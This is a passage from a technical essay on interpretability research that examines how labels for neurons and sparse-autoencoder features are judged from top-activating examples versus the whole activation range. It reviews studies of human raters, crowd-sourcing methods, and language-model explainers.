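Shared dimensions may also play a part. The neuron whose activations best match the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Bricken and colleagues point out that languages are convenient for a network to superpose because they rarely occur together. Their Hebrew feature also activates weakly on other things, especially other languages with non-Latin scripts. If those weak activations are interference, they aren't random like the interference in the 512-dimensional calculation. If a network superposes similar, mutually exclusive concepts, its weak activations would look related to the strong ones, and a reader could easily mistake interference for a concept that comes in degrees.

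### When the test is wrong and the feature is right

Measuring purity requires a test for the concept, and the test can make mistakes. Bricken and colleagues faced this problem with a feature for DNA sequences, which activates on long strings of the capital letters A, T, C and G. Their test compared the probability of a string under a model of random ATCG letters with its probability in ordinary text. Because a token such as "CAT" has other uses, they always applied the test to at least two tokens together.

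The test and the feature agreed well overall, with a correlation of 0.8. All ten randomly chosen examples with activations above 6 were DNA. At lower activations, the feature often activated where the test found no DNA, which looks just like the Arabic feature's impurity.

The researchers then read random examples at four activation levels, one of them zero, including cases where the feature and the test disagreed. In all but two of these disagreements, the feature did indicate a DNA sequence. The test had missed sequences written in groups, such as "TGG AGT", because of the space. It also rejected the opening characters of "5'-TCT", which mark one end of a strand. Those characters aren't DNA letters, but DNA letters should follow them, and switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting what came next. In one example, the test found a real DNA sequence while the feature was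 inactive, but the feature became active one token later.

These mistakes tend to occur at low activations, plausibly because they involve atypical examples of DNA. A sequence with spaces, punctuation or only a few letters so far activates the feature less strongly, and a strict test is also more likely to reject it. The mistakes therefore exaggerate the decline in purity at low activations, and could make a completely pure feature look impure.

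It is uncertain how much this affects the Arabic result. Unicode identifies script much more clearly than a random-letter model identifies DNA, so the test has less room for error. But spaces and punctuation inside Arabic text don't belong to any one script. Bricken and colleagues attribute a significant part of the apparent errors among the Hebrew feature's *strong* activations to such shared characters. These characters may also explain some of the 75% of barely active tokens that don't count as Arabic, though they seem unlikely to explain most of them.

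A test can also be too broad. For a feature that activates on base64, an encoding of data as letters and digits, the correlation with the test was only 0.38. The test also accepted hexadecimal strings, which a different feature activates on. This error makes the base64 feature seem to miss instances of its concept, but it doesn't make the feature's weak activations seem impure. It could even hide real impurity, because if the feature were weakly active on hexadecimal strings, the test would count them as base64.

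Bricken and colleagues say they picked these features because they were easy to test. Most concepts are harder to test because they don't have their own alphabet. For a feature about fantasy games, someone has to decide whether a weakly activating sentence about a castle fits the label, and the measured purity depends on how strictly they judge.

### Newer measurements

Tigges and colleagues report similar evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger and more recent open model. They found that the more strongly a neuron activates, the more precisely they can describe what activates it.

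Another approach is to start from a concept that people have already labelled and ask where its instances fall in the activation range. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, did this with images and texts in which annotators had marked the parts belonging to each concept, such as an animal in a photograph or a joyful passage in a comment. For each concept they found a direction in the model's internal state and compared its activations on tokens inside the concept with those on tokens from samples without it. (In an image, a token is a small patch.)

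On a dataset of labelled surfaces and materials, researchers measured the share of a concept's own tokens that had a higher activation than 98% of the tokens outside it. The average share rose through the early layers and levelled off in the middle ones, peaking at only about 40%. The other 60% had activations in a range that also contained many outside tokens. Most images containing the concept still had at least one token above the 98% threshold.

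The 98% threshold also lets through many tokens from outside the concept, because 2% of those tokens exceed it by definition. If a concept covers 1% of all tokens and 40% of those exceed the threshold, they make up 0.4% of all tokens, while the outside tokens that exceed it make up almost 2%. Only about 17% of the tokens above the threshold would then belong to the concept. This fits Goldberg and colleagues' finding that activations well above the threshold give the best evidence for a concept. Detection improved when they used only the strongest activations and got worse when they included more than the top 5 to 10% of the concept's own tokens.

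They also offer an explanation for why a few tokens separate from the rest. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Consider an attention head that both looks for a concept and writes the same concept back. If *s*ᵢ is the concept's activation at token *i*, one layer changes it to

$$s_i + \lambda\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(\gamma s_i s_j)$$

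The softmax turns the products into weights that sum to 1, and *λ* and *γ* are positive constants. A token with a high activation puts more weight on other tokens with high activations, so it receives a larger addition. Goldberg and colleagues prove that every gap between two tokens grows, and that gaps near the top grow fastest when the weighted activations have a long upper tail. After enough layers, the weights concentrate on the extreme tokens and the relative differences fade.

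The proof describes an idealised head, but the researchers found heads that partly match it for every concept in the models they studied. Removing these heads shrank the gap between the top tokens and the rest more than removing randomly chosen heads did. If the account is right, the middle of the range contains many real instances of the concept that attention hasn't amplified, mixed with unrelated tokens. The directions come from known concepts, so the study shows where a concept's instances fall along its direction but not what else a reader would find when trying to name an unknown feature.

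Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe a case of the latter kind in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. They examined a feature from a transcoder, which is built like an SAE but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. In the top seven deciles of its activations, the feature is active inside docstrings, the passages in Python code that describe what a function does. In the lowest three deciles, it is active in a wider range of contexts outside code. The strongest examples therefore represent about 70% of the active inputs fairly well. In the invented population, by contrast, A texts make up only 55% of the top decile and almost none of the other nine.

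Quirke and colleagues then tried to remove the weaker activations by training transcoders whose features are either 0 or 1. If impurity were just a by-product of allowing weak activations, the features should have become cleaner with little loss of accuracy. On average they became easier to explain, but the transcoders reproduced the model's behaviour less accurately. The transcoders also produced more features that were active extremely often, including one active on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. On the smaller of the two language models, the improvement in explainability disappeared when the researchers weighted each feature by how often it was active.

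The researchers suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved into the very frequent features, and that some mixing can't be eliminated. This would count against a badly aimed direction as the whole explanation, because correcting the direction would remove the impurity instead of moving it. But they say they can't prove it, and their results vary. In a single training run on the larger model, the binary features kept their advantage after weighting, scoring 0.80 against 0.66 for ordinary ones on a test in which a language model judges whether a highlighted token really activates the feature.

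## What human raters miss when they see only the top

Researchers often ask people to check whether a label fits a feature. These raters usually see the same kind of examples that produced the label, so they can easily miss the errors that top-activating examples cause.

### The usual question

In the usual design, crowd workers see the inputs that most activate a neuron, with one or more descriptions, and rate how well each description matches the set. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, three methods for labelling neurons in vision models, were all tested this way by their developers.

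Let *T* be the set of top examples and *E* the set of inputs that the description covers. A careful rater's answer then estimates

$$\frac{|T \cap E|}{|T|}$$

Raters who see only the top-activating examples, *T*, can measure a description's recall on *T*, but not on all the inputs that activate the neuron. If they saw ten active inputs chosen at random and the description fitted all of them, we could be 95% confident that its recall was above 74%. A description that fits all of the top ten gives no such guarantee. Suppose a feature responds strongly to A texts and weakly to B texts, and fewer than one in ten of the texts that activate it are A texts. Its top ten would all be A texts, so raters would approve the label "kind A". If they saw ten random active texts instead, most would be B texts, and they would reject the label.

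The design doesn't measure precision, since raters never see an input that fits the description but leaves the neuron inactive. The "stop" feature activates on that word after "don't" and, more weakly, after "won't". Its top examples all fit both "the word *stop*" and "*stop* after *don't*", so raters can't tell that the first label is far too broad and the second too narrow.

Adding raters doesn't solve either problem. It averages out individual mistakes, such as the patterns that annotators in the BERT study saw in random sentences, but every rater still looks at the same top examples.

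### Testing people on less extreme images

If people understood a feature from its top examples, they should be able to predict its response to other inputs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this without verbal labels in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Each crowd worker saw nine images that strongly activated a feature and nine that activated it least, then had to pick which of two other images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The study covered 767 features in nine vision models, and about 76,000 responses passed its quality checks.

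With natural photographs as the reference images, workers chose correctly about 80% of the time on the easiest version of the task, in which the two images to compare were also among the most and least activating in the dataset. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the experiment with less extreme test images, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the feature's activations. They still took the reference images from the extremes.

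Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and it dropped further at lower percentiles. When the reference images were synthetic images generated to activate the feature, accuracy at the 99th percentile was close to chance. An image at that percentile still activates the feature more strongly than 99% of images do, but in a collection of a million, 10,000 images rank above it, and a list of top examples would show only the first few. How well people did on a feature's top examples was a poor guide to how well they understood it at less extreme activations.

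The experiment can't separate two possible causes of the drop. The reference images may have given people the wrong idea of the feature, or people may have had the right idea but found the less extreme images harder to tell apart. Reference images from the same percentiles as the test images would have helped to separate these causes, since they would correct a wrong idea without making the test images any easier to tell apart.

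Zimmermann and colleagues did consider whether the harder task was unfair. They reasoned that if a feature responded to one thing at the top and another lower down, its activations should form separate peaks. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, so they expected the feature to behave similarly at both levels. This is weak evidence, because two kinds of input can easily produce what looks like a single peak. For the invented feature, the density of active texts peaks at about 8,000 per unit of activation, near an activation of 2. It falls to about 330 near 5 and rises again to only 400 at 6. On a chart tall enough to show the main peak, that dip would take up less than 1% of the height, yet it separates the two kinds of text, with almost all B texts to its left and almost all A texts to its right.

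### Rating each part of the range

A more direct approach is to show raters the weaker activations too. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 when they compared SAE features with neurons, to avoid a weakness of their earlier work, which had focused on top examples. They explain that many polysemantic neurons appear to represent a single thing in their top examples, and only the weaker activations show that they respond to more than one.

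One of the paper's authors, Adam Jermyn, did all the rating, blinded. For each feature or neuron, Jermyn formed one hypothesis from examples across the whole activation range and then scored individual intervals against it. The intervals were the 11 equal-width slices between zero and the maximum. The rubric also took into account the feature's effect on the model's output, meaning the tokens that it makes more likely to come next:

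| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the hypothesis | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens in the examples fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the feature's effects on the output fit it | 0–3 |
| If some output effects don't fit, whether their size sets them apart from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the hypothesis is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14 rather than 15 because an interval with full marks for its output effects has no misfits to separate. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for intervals of SAE features and 0 for neurons. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

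The total score is a crude measure of how much better the higher intervals fitted the hypotheses than the lower ones. Only the five points in the second row depend mainly on the examples in the interval. The other rows concern the hypothesis as a whole or the feature's output and can contribute up to 9 points together. In theory, an interval could therefore pass the threshold of 8 even if its examples completely contradicted the hypothesis, though a rater who noticed the contradiction would presumably lose some confidence in the hypothesis. A total of 12 requires at least 3 of the 5 points for the examples, so the high median for SAE features can't come from the other rows alone.

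Because equal-width intervals overrepresent strong activations, they also make a label based on the top examples look more accurate than it is. Suppose the invented feature's highest activation is 9.2. Each of the eleven intervals is then about 0.84 wide, and A texts are the majority in the top five. A rater who sampled the intervals evenly would find the label "kind A" mostly right in five of the eleven, although it fits only 5.6% of the active texts. This is still a far more accurate assessment than that of raters who saw only the top ten examples, who would approve the label outright.

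Rating was slow, so the sample is small, with an average of 2.5 out of 11 possible intervals scored per feature or neuron. The scores also come from one person with a stake in the method. Blinding reduces the risk of bias but may not remove it, since someone who knows both kinds of example well could often guess which is which. The gap between 12 and 0 is too large for this bias to matter much. The difference between higher and lower intervals is harder to judge, and no second rater checked it.

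### Rating explanations over all inputs

Interval ratings still say little about precision, because the examples come from inputs that activate the feature. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, the conference version of the 2025 preprint, describe a crowd study that covers inactive inputs too. Their raters don't judge whether a description suits a neuron. They see the description and 15 images, and select the images in which the concept is present. The researchers then compare these answers with the neuron's activations, using the correlation over all *N* images in the dataset:

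$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar a_i\,\bar c_i, \qquad \bar a_i = \frac{a_i-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}, \quad \bar c_i = \frac{c_i-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation on image *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. Subtracting the mean *μ* and dividing by the standard deviation *σ* puts the two on a common scale. The correlation falls both when the neuron activates without the concept and when the concept appears without activating the neuron.

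For the invented feature, the label "kind A" has a correlation of 0.52 with the activations, "kind B" has 0.72 and "kind A or B" has 0.83. Raters who saw only the top ten texts would approve "kind A", the label with the lowest correlation. Even so, 0.52 is high for a label that misses 94% of the active texts. Each A text affects the correlation much more than each B text, because a typical A text lies about five standard deviations above the mean activation and a typical B text only 1.4. Correlation therefore takes account of the weaker activations, but not in proportion to their number.

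#### Choosing which images to show

The dataset was the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Having three raters label every image for one explanation of one neuron would cost $600, at $0.004 a rating. A small random sample costs less but is nearly useless for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of including none of them.

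Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which draws informative inputs more often and then corrects for having done so. The ideal choice is to draw each image in proportion to the size of its contribution to the correlation:

$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|$$

The activations are known in advance but the concept labels are not, since the raters have yet to provide them. To guide the sampling, the researchers estimate the labels with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. They then mix the resulting distribution with a uniform one, *p*:

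$$q(x) = (1-\gamma)\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + \gamma\,p(x), \qquad \gamma = 0.2$$

The final estimate weights each rated image by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so an image that this scheme draws 100 times as often as uniform sampling would counts for a hundredth as much each time. The uniform part keeps *q* from falling below a fifth of *p*, so no weight can exceed 5. Without it, one image that SigLIP had wrongly given a low score could dominate the result.

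Importance sampling reached the accuracy of uniform sampling with about one thirteenth as many images. The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, importance sampling reduced the average error in the correlation from 68% to 9% of its true value for the half or so of the concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For the concepts it could barely recognise, the error was 27% with either method.

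#### Combining unreliable answers

Crowd workers also make mistakes. In a test on ten neurons with known concepts, they answered wrongly about 23% of the time. That error rate is too high to measure a rare concept reliably. If 50 of 50,000 images contained the concept, someone who labelled them all with random errors at that rate would correctly select about 40 and wrongly select about 11,500. A true correlation of 0.5 would then be measured as about 0.02.

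The remedy is to collect several answers per image and combine them with Bayes' rule. If each rater errs independently at rate *η*, then *y* answers of "present" and *n* of "absent" change the odds that the concept is there as follows:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{y-n}$$

With *η* = 0.23, each additional "present" label multiplies the odds by about 3.3. Suppose the concept has a 5% prior probability and two out of three raters select the image. A majority vote would count the concept as present, but by Bayes' rule the probability is only 15%. If all three raters select the image, the probability is still only 66%.

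The prior can be the same for every image (the researchers use 5%) or come from SigLIP's estimate for that image. Using SigLIP's estimate combines the judgements of people and a model, and the model can outweigh the people. If SigLIP's estimate is 0.1%, the probability stays below 4% even when three raters all see the concept.

The Bayesian method needs about a third as many ratings per image, and together the two techniques cut costs about 40-fold. The 2025 preprint reported larger savings, 30-fold from sampling and 5-fold from combining answers, but the later figures are a better guide. The rater error in the preprint was only 13%, measured in a test with half as many neurons and half as many images per neuron.

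#### Which explanations did best

The main study covered 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B-16 (a vision transformer). Five methods each produced one explanation per neuron. Three raters judged each of 180 images per explanation, and the study cost $2,160.

Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and fits that sum to the neuron's whole activation range. Here the researchers restricted it to a single concept. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a separate model that relates images to text, to find a concept that matches the neuron. INVERT picks the class label whose images are best separated from other images by the neuron's activation. Describe-and-Dissect has a language model write a description based on the most activating images. MAIA uses a language-model agent,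 which can also generate and edit images to test possible descriptions.

The average correlations were as follows, with the SigLIP prior and with the same 5% prior for every image:

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, 5% prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
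| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is probably because it was the only method optimised to explain the whole activation range. They attribute the weaker results of MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect partly to a focus on highly activating images, which makes the descriptions too specific for lower activations. They also note that the quality of these descriptions varied more from neuron to neuron.

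The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out others. The winning method learned its explanations from SigLIP's labels, and a version of SigLIP then supplied the prior for the raters' answers, which could favour explanations that suit SigLIP. With the 5% prior, the lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks and is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.06 on ResNet-50 and 0.43 on ViT-B-16). A preliminary comparison, which SigLIP scored without human raters, included a version of Linear Explanations that learned from ImageNet's class labels instead. It scored 0.179 on ResNet-50, slightly below both CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, but clearly beat them on ViT-B-16.

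INVERT also doesn't fit neatly into a simple contrast between the top and the whole range, because it maximises the probability that an image with the concept has a higher activation than one without it, which depends on the entire ranking. The two language-model methods used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, which are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models might write better descriptions from the same images.

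A further test, which used neither raters nor SigLIP's judgements of the images, gives the ranking some independent support. For each class in three other datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365), the researchers picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose explanation was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well its activation identified that class. The neurons chosen using Linear Explanations did best on all three datasets, but on Places365 they scored only 0.727 against 0.726 for CLIP-Dissect, where 0.5 is chance.

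Covering the whole activation range isn't enough, either. Clustered Compositional Explanations splits a neuron's activations into five clusters and explains each separately. In the automatic scoring, its correlations reached only 0.15 on ResNet-50 and 0.06 on ViT-B-16, against 0.38 and 0.35 for Linear Explanations when it could use several concepts. The preprint suggests this is probably because the older method's vocabulary lacks concepts, such as animal species, needed to explain late neurons in ImageNet classifiers.

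All the human-rated correlations are low. The best method, with the SigLIP prior, averaged 0.21 across the two models, so its explanations account for less than 5% of the variation in activation. Some of the shortfall probably comes from allowing only one concept per neuron, since one ResNet-50 neuron, for example, activates on both trains and invertebrates. Some comes from the raters, who agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), they scored 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16, while three of the researchers scored 0.77 on the ten test neurons. A few ViT-B-16 neurons did have explanations with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to activate only on mountain goats.

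Looking only at the top examples might be less misleading for SAE features. Oikarinen and colleagues expect language-model methods to do better on SAE features, because these more often represent one thing and their strongest inputs should describe them better. The study included no SAE features, so this is a conjecture. The Arabic-script feature partly supports it, because a label based on the top examples fits most of the feature's active tokens, though not most of the weakest ones.

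## What language-model explainers write from the top and from the whole range

Paulo and colleagues tested how much the choice of examples matters for more than 500 SAE features by keeping the explainer fixed and changing only the examples it read. Explanations written from top-activating examples missed more of the weaker activations, but explanations written from the whole activation range were sometimes too vague to be useful.

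### What the explainer reads and writes

In the explainer's prompt, double angle brackets mark the activating tokens in each excerpt. The prompt also includes worked examples, one of which marks the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", with activations between 5 and 9. The sample answer describes common idioms in text with a positive sentiment. The explainer then reads 40 excerpts for a new feature and puts its explanation on the last line of its reply. In EleutherAI's 2024 version of the pipeline, the average explanation was 30 tokens long, or a little over 20 words.

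Several of the instructions favour a single neat concept. That does little harm when the examples all show the same thing. When they have two themes, the instructions probably affect the explanation as follows:

| Instruction (paraphrased) | Likely effect when the examples have two themes |
|---|---|
| Describe what the examples have in common | The explainer picks the more frequent theme, or something vague enough to cover both |
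| Leave out uninformative examples | It treats the rarer theme as noise |
| Don't list possible interpretations | It avoids answers of the form "A or B" |
| Keep the explanation short | It drops exceptions |
| Treat each token's activation as its importance | It gives the strong activations more weight |

The last instruction seems to matter little. When Paulo and colleagues removed the activations from the prompt, median accuracy fell by only 0.01. They report no separate tests of the other four instructions.

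The brackets can also hide weak activations inside a strong excerpt. According to *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, the Delphi library normally sets the threshold for marking a token at 30% of the excerpt's maximum activation. In an excerpt that peaks at 10, a token with an activation of 2 would therefore look the same to the explainer as one with an activation of zero.

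Newer prompts contain similar instructions. *ADAG* (2026), a method for describing maps of how features influence one another, instructs its explainer to describe what makes a neuron "strongly activate" and, in a companion prompt, to describe what the neuron adds to the output in "as few words as possible". An explainer that follows the first instruction will describe the top of the activation range even if it has seen the rest.

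### The same explainer with different examples

The comparison used features from a 131,000-feature SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B, Google's open language model. Llama 3.1 70B wrote each explanation from 40 examples, which were taken from the feature's strongest activations, at random from all its active inputs, or from each quantile in turn. Paulo and colleagues tested each explanation on 100 active texts, ten from each decile, and 100 inactive ones.

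Besides detection, they used fuzzing and an embedding score. In fuzzing, Llama was given texts with some tokens marked and judged from the explanation whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. For the embedding score, a small model turned the explanation and the texts into vectors, and the score is the probability that an active text is closer to the explanation than an inactive one. Chance is 0.5 on all three scores. The table gives the median for each source of examples, with the range of the middle half of the features in brackets.

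| Source of the 40 examples | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) | 0.70 (0.58–0.80) |
| Random active | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.76 (0.68–0.86) | 0.66 (0.56–0.78) |
| Quantiles | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.77 (0.69–0.87) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) |
| None (a random explanation) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) |

The medians differ much less than individual features' scores do, and the top examples even rank first on the embedding score. That score deserves less weight, because in a separate check by Paulo and colleagues its correlation with human ratings was only 0.32, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing. Random and quantile sampling gave nearly the same results, as expected, because a random sample of 40 has only a 1.5% chance of missing any particular decile.

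A gap of 0.02 in detection makes the choice of examples look unimportant, but it conceals two larger changes in opposite directions. Let *r*_d be the share of active texts from decile *d* that the scorer accepts, and *s* the share of inactive texts that it rejects. Then

$$\text{detection accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=1}^{10} r_d + s\right)$$

Explanations from top examples had a higher *s*, so they were better at ruling out inactive texts, but their *r*_d was lower, especially in the weakest deciles. Accuracy also fell towards the weakest deciles for the other explanations, but less steeply. The two changes can nearly cancel. For example, if switching to top examples lowers the average *r*_d by 0.10 and raises *s* by 0.06, accuracy falls by just 0.02. The broader explanations sometimes described the strongest examples less well.

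It isn't obvious which kind of explanation is better. The detection test uses equal numbers of active and inactive texts, whereas a typical SAE feature is inactive on almost all text. Suppose a narrow explanation matches 60% of the active texts and 2% of the inactive ones, while a broad one matches 75% and 5%. The broad explanation scores higher on detection, 0.85 to 0.79. But if only one text in 1,000 activates the feature, the broad explanation's precision is 1.5%, about half the narrow one's 2.9%.

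EleutherAI had found a similar pattern in 2024 with SAE features from GPT-2. It also tried intermediate schemes, such as sampling from the 200 strongest examples, or mixing 20 of those with 20 drawn from the whole range. Explanations written from the top examples were narrow, while those written from examples spread evenly over the range scored better on weak activations. EleutherAI points out that explanations should score higher when the explainer's examples and the test examples come from the same distribution. Some of the advantage therefore comes from this match. That isn't a problem if the explanation is meant to describe all the inputs that activate the feature.

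### The buffer feature and the food feature

Paulo and colleagues publish two cases in full, one in which a wider, random sample helped and one in which it hurt. In the first, from the top examples, Llama described a feature in layer 8 as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another in the physical world, chemistry or computing. The random sample also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character, and Llama's new explanation mentioned these alongside buffers, zones and cushions. The detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93 and the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95.

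These scores put a lower limit on recall. Detection accuracy is the average of recall and *s*, and *s* can't exceed 1, so recall must be at least twice the accuracy minus 1. The whole-range explanation therefore covered at least 86% of the active texts, and the explanation from top examples covered at least 48%. The second explanation's true recall was probably not much higher than 48%, because few random texts mention buffers and the scorer should have rejected nearly all the inactive ones. It seems to have missed about half of the texts that activate the feature, even though it sounds complete.

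The feature may simply respond to the letters "buff", which neither explanation mentions. If so, the narrow explanation is in a sense wrong about the strong activations too, because it describes an abstract idea that links chemistry to computing when the examples may share only their spelling. The top examples could not have settled this, since all of them would fit both the abstract idea and the spelling.

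The second case is a feature in layer 32. Llama's explanation from the top examples was food and events involving food, often with leftovers, and it scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. Its explanation from the random sample was that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That explanation scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, barely better than chance.

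Llama apparently had enough food-related examples to find the theme but missed it. The food explanation's detection score of 0.89 means that it fit at least 78% of the active texts, which came equally from all ten deciles, so a random sample of 40 should contain about 31 examples that fit it. Llama may have missed the theme because food is less prominent in the weaker excerpts or because many of the marked tokens were ordinary words such as "of".

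A better explainer might therefore have described the food feature correctly. It couldn't have done the same for the buffer feature, because "Buffy" was missing from the examples. The paper presents the two cases as illustrations and doesn't report how common each kind of failure is.

### Whether people or stronger models do better

A person also wrote explanations for 100 of the features. The median detection score was 0.74 for the person, 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.74 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.70 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The gain from a larger model seemed to level off once the explainer was as capable as the 70B model, although Paulo and colleagues had tuned their prompt for Llama and not for Claude. On token-by-token simulation, the person's median was higher than Claude's, at 0.36 against 0.30. EleutherAI adds that people don't necessarily write with such scores in mind, so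 explanations that people find good might need a different measure.

An explainer that sees only top-activating examples has the same limit as human raters who do. If two features share their 40 top-activating examples, but one is also weakly active on thousands of unrelated texts, the explainer can't distinguish them, however carefully it reads. A stronger model may make better guesses, for instance that a feature active on "buffer" might be responding to the word's spelling, but it can't confirm them from these examples.

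Recent measurements fit this argument. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Claude Sonnet 5 explained 512 SAE features of the open model Qwen3.6-27B from each feature's 16 strongest excerpts. Its explanations covered 71% of the active test texts, but only 37% of those in the lowest of four equal-width bands of activation. The 71% is probably too high for all active inputs, because equal-width bands overrepresent strong activations. If four-fifths of a feature's active inputs were in the lowest band, and the explanation covered 37% of those and 80% of the rest, it would cover about 46% overall. The researchers didn't give Claude examples from the whole range, so some of the weak activations it missed may be hard to describe from any examples.

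In another experiment, they trained a language model to write texts that activate a given direction as strongly as possible, and gave Claude 16 of these texts instead of the corpus excerpts. The generated texts were less varied, and the explanations became much narrower. These explanations covered 38% of the active texts and rejected 99% of the negative test texts, up from 91%.

When Claude was given corpus excerpts for one feature, it described the feature as reporting scientific findings, with words such as "identified", "found" and "revealed". When it was given the generated texts, it described a recurring sentence in which a computational analysis identifies dozens of known and novel compounds. Detection was 0.88 with the corpus excerpts and 0.62 with the generated texts.

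The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the generated texts. They contained only about half as many tokens, and the test used corpus texts, which favours an explainer that has read corpus excerpts. Picking the 16 most varied generated texts hardly helped, which suggests that all of them showed roughly the same aspect of the feature. But the same strong explainer was used throughout, and it still didn't make up for narrow examples.

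Van der Ben and colleagues compared the effects of changing the explainer and drawing new examples. They measured how consistently features keep their relative scores, where 1 means perfect consistency. For detection scores on the small model Pythia-160M, consistency was 0.75 when they switched the explainer between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, but 0.18 when they drew new activating examples. The explanations stayed similar in meaning even when the scores changed a lot, so much of the instability probably comes from the examples used for scoring.

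Newer models do improve explanations on another measure, how often texts written from an explanation activate the feature. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such texts from Neuronpedia explanations by GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For Gemma 2 9B, the success rate rose from 21% with GPT-4o mini to about 40% with the newer models in one layer, and from 28% to 49% in another. The gains for the larger Gemma 2 27B were small, and in one layer GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini.

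Generating texts in this way tests an explanation's precision but not its recall, so one as narrow as "*stop* after *don't*" could pass every time. *Circuit Insights* notes that Neuronpedia's procedure isn't documented in detail, but it appears to rely on top-activating examples. The newer models seem to have become better at describing exactly what those examples share, but we can't tell from this whether they miss fewer of the weaker activations.

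Some recent explainers, including *SAEVerbalizer* and one trained by He and colleagues, translate a feature's direction straight into words without using any examples. They may still be biased towards top activations. He and colleagues first trained their explainer to imitate Neuronpedia's explanations. They then had it propose several explanations per feature and trained it to prefer those whose generated texts produced the highest activation. An explanation that led to one very strong activation would therefore beat one that reliably led to many moderate ones.

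### Explainers that run their own experiments

An explainer can go beyond its examples if it can write new texts and measure how the feature responds. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built from GPT-5. The system starts with a feature's ten strongest examples and proposes four hypotheses, whereas the usual prompt asks for one answer. For each hypothesis, it writes a test text, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis or tries another text. If it accepts several hypotheses, the final explanation can include them all.

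The experiments corrected some labels that were too broad. In a single pass, GPT-5 had described one feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". The feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't", and the revised explanation mentions only "can't". Some experiments also found weak activations. A feature that responds strongly to "terrestrial" was weakly active on "aquatic" when the two words appeared in the same list, and its explanation now includes this.

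Han and colleagues compared the system with single-pass GPT-5 explanations in four layers of each of three models. On average, the share of generated texts that activated the feature rose from 0.30 with single-pass explanations to 0.59 with the system. A text counted only if it reached half the highest activation among the original examples, so this share measures success in the upper part of the range. On existing texts with high, medium and low activations, the average correlation between predicted and real activations rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The individual comparisons are noisy because they used ten features per layer. The larger gain for strong activations makes sense, since the system starts from strong examples and looks for strong responses.

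*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports a similar improvement, but its headline figures are hard to interpret. The system revises an initial explanation from top examples over up to four rounds, then ranks all the versions on seven measures. A revised version came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With four revisions and one original, all equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance.

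Their individual cases are more persuasive. One feature's original explanation described expressions of knowledge in technical troubleshooting, and all four revisions added that the text was informal French. For another feature, explanations about code and equations scored about as well as explanations about medical and scientific terms. The system flagged the feature as having several meanings and reported the competing explanations, which an explainer limited to one short phrase can't do.

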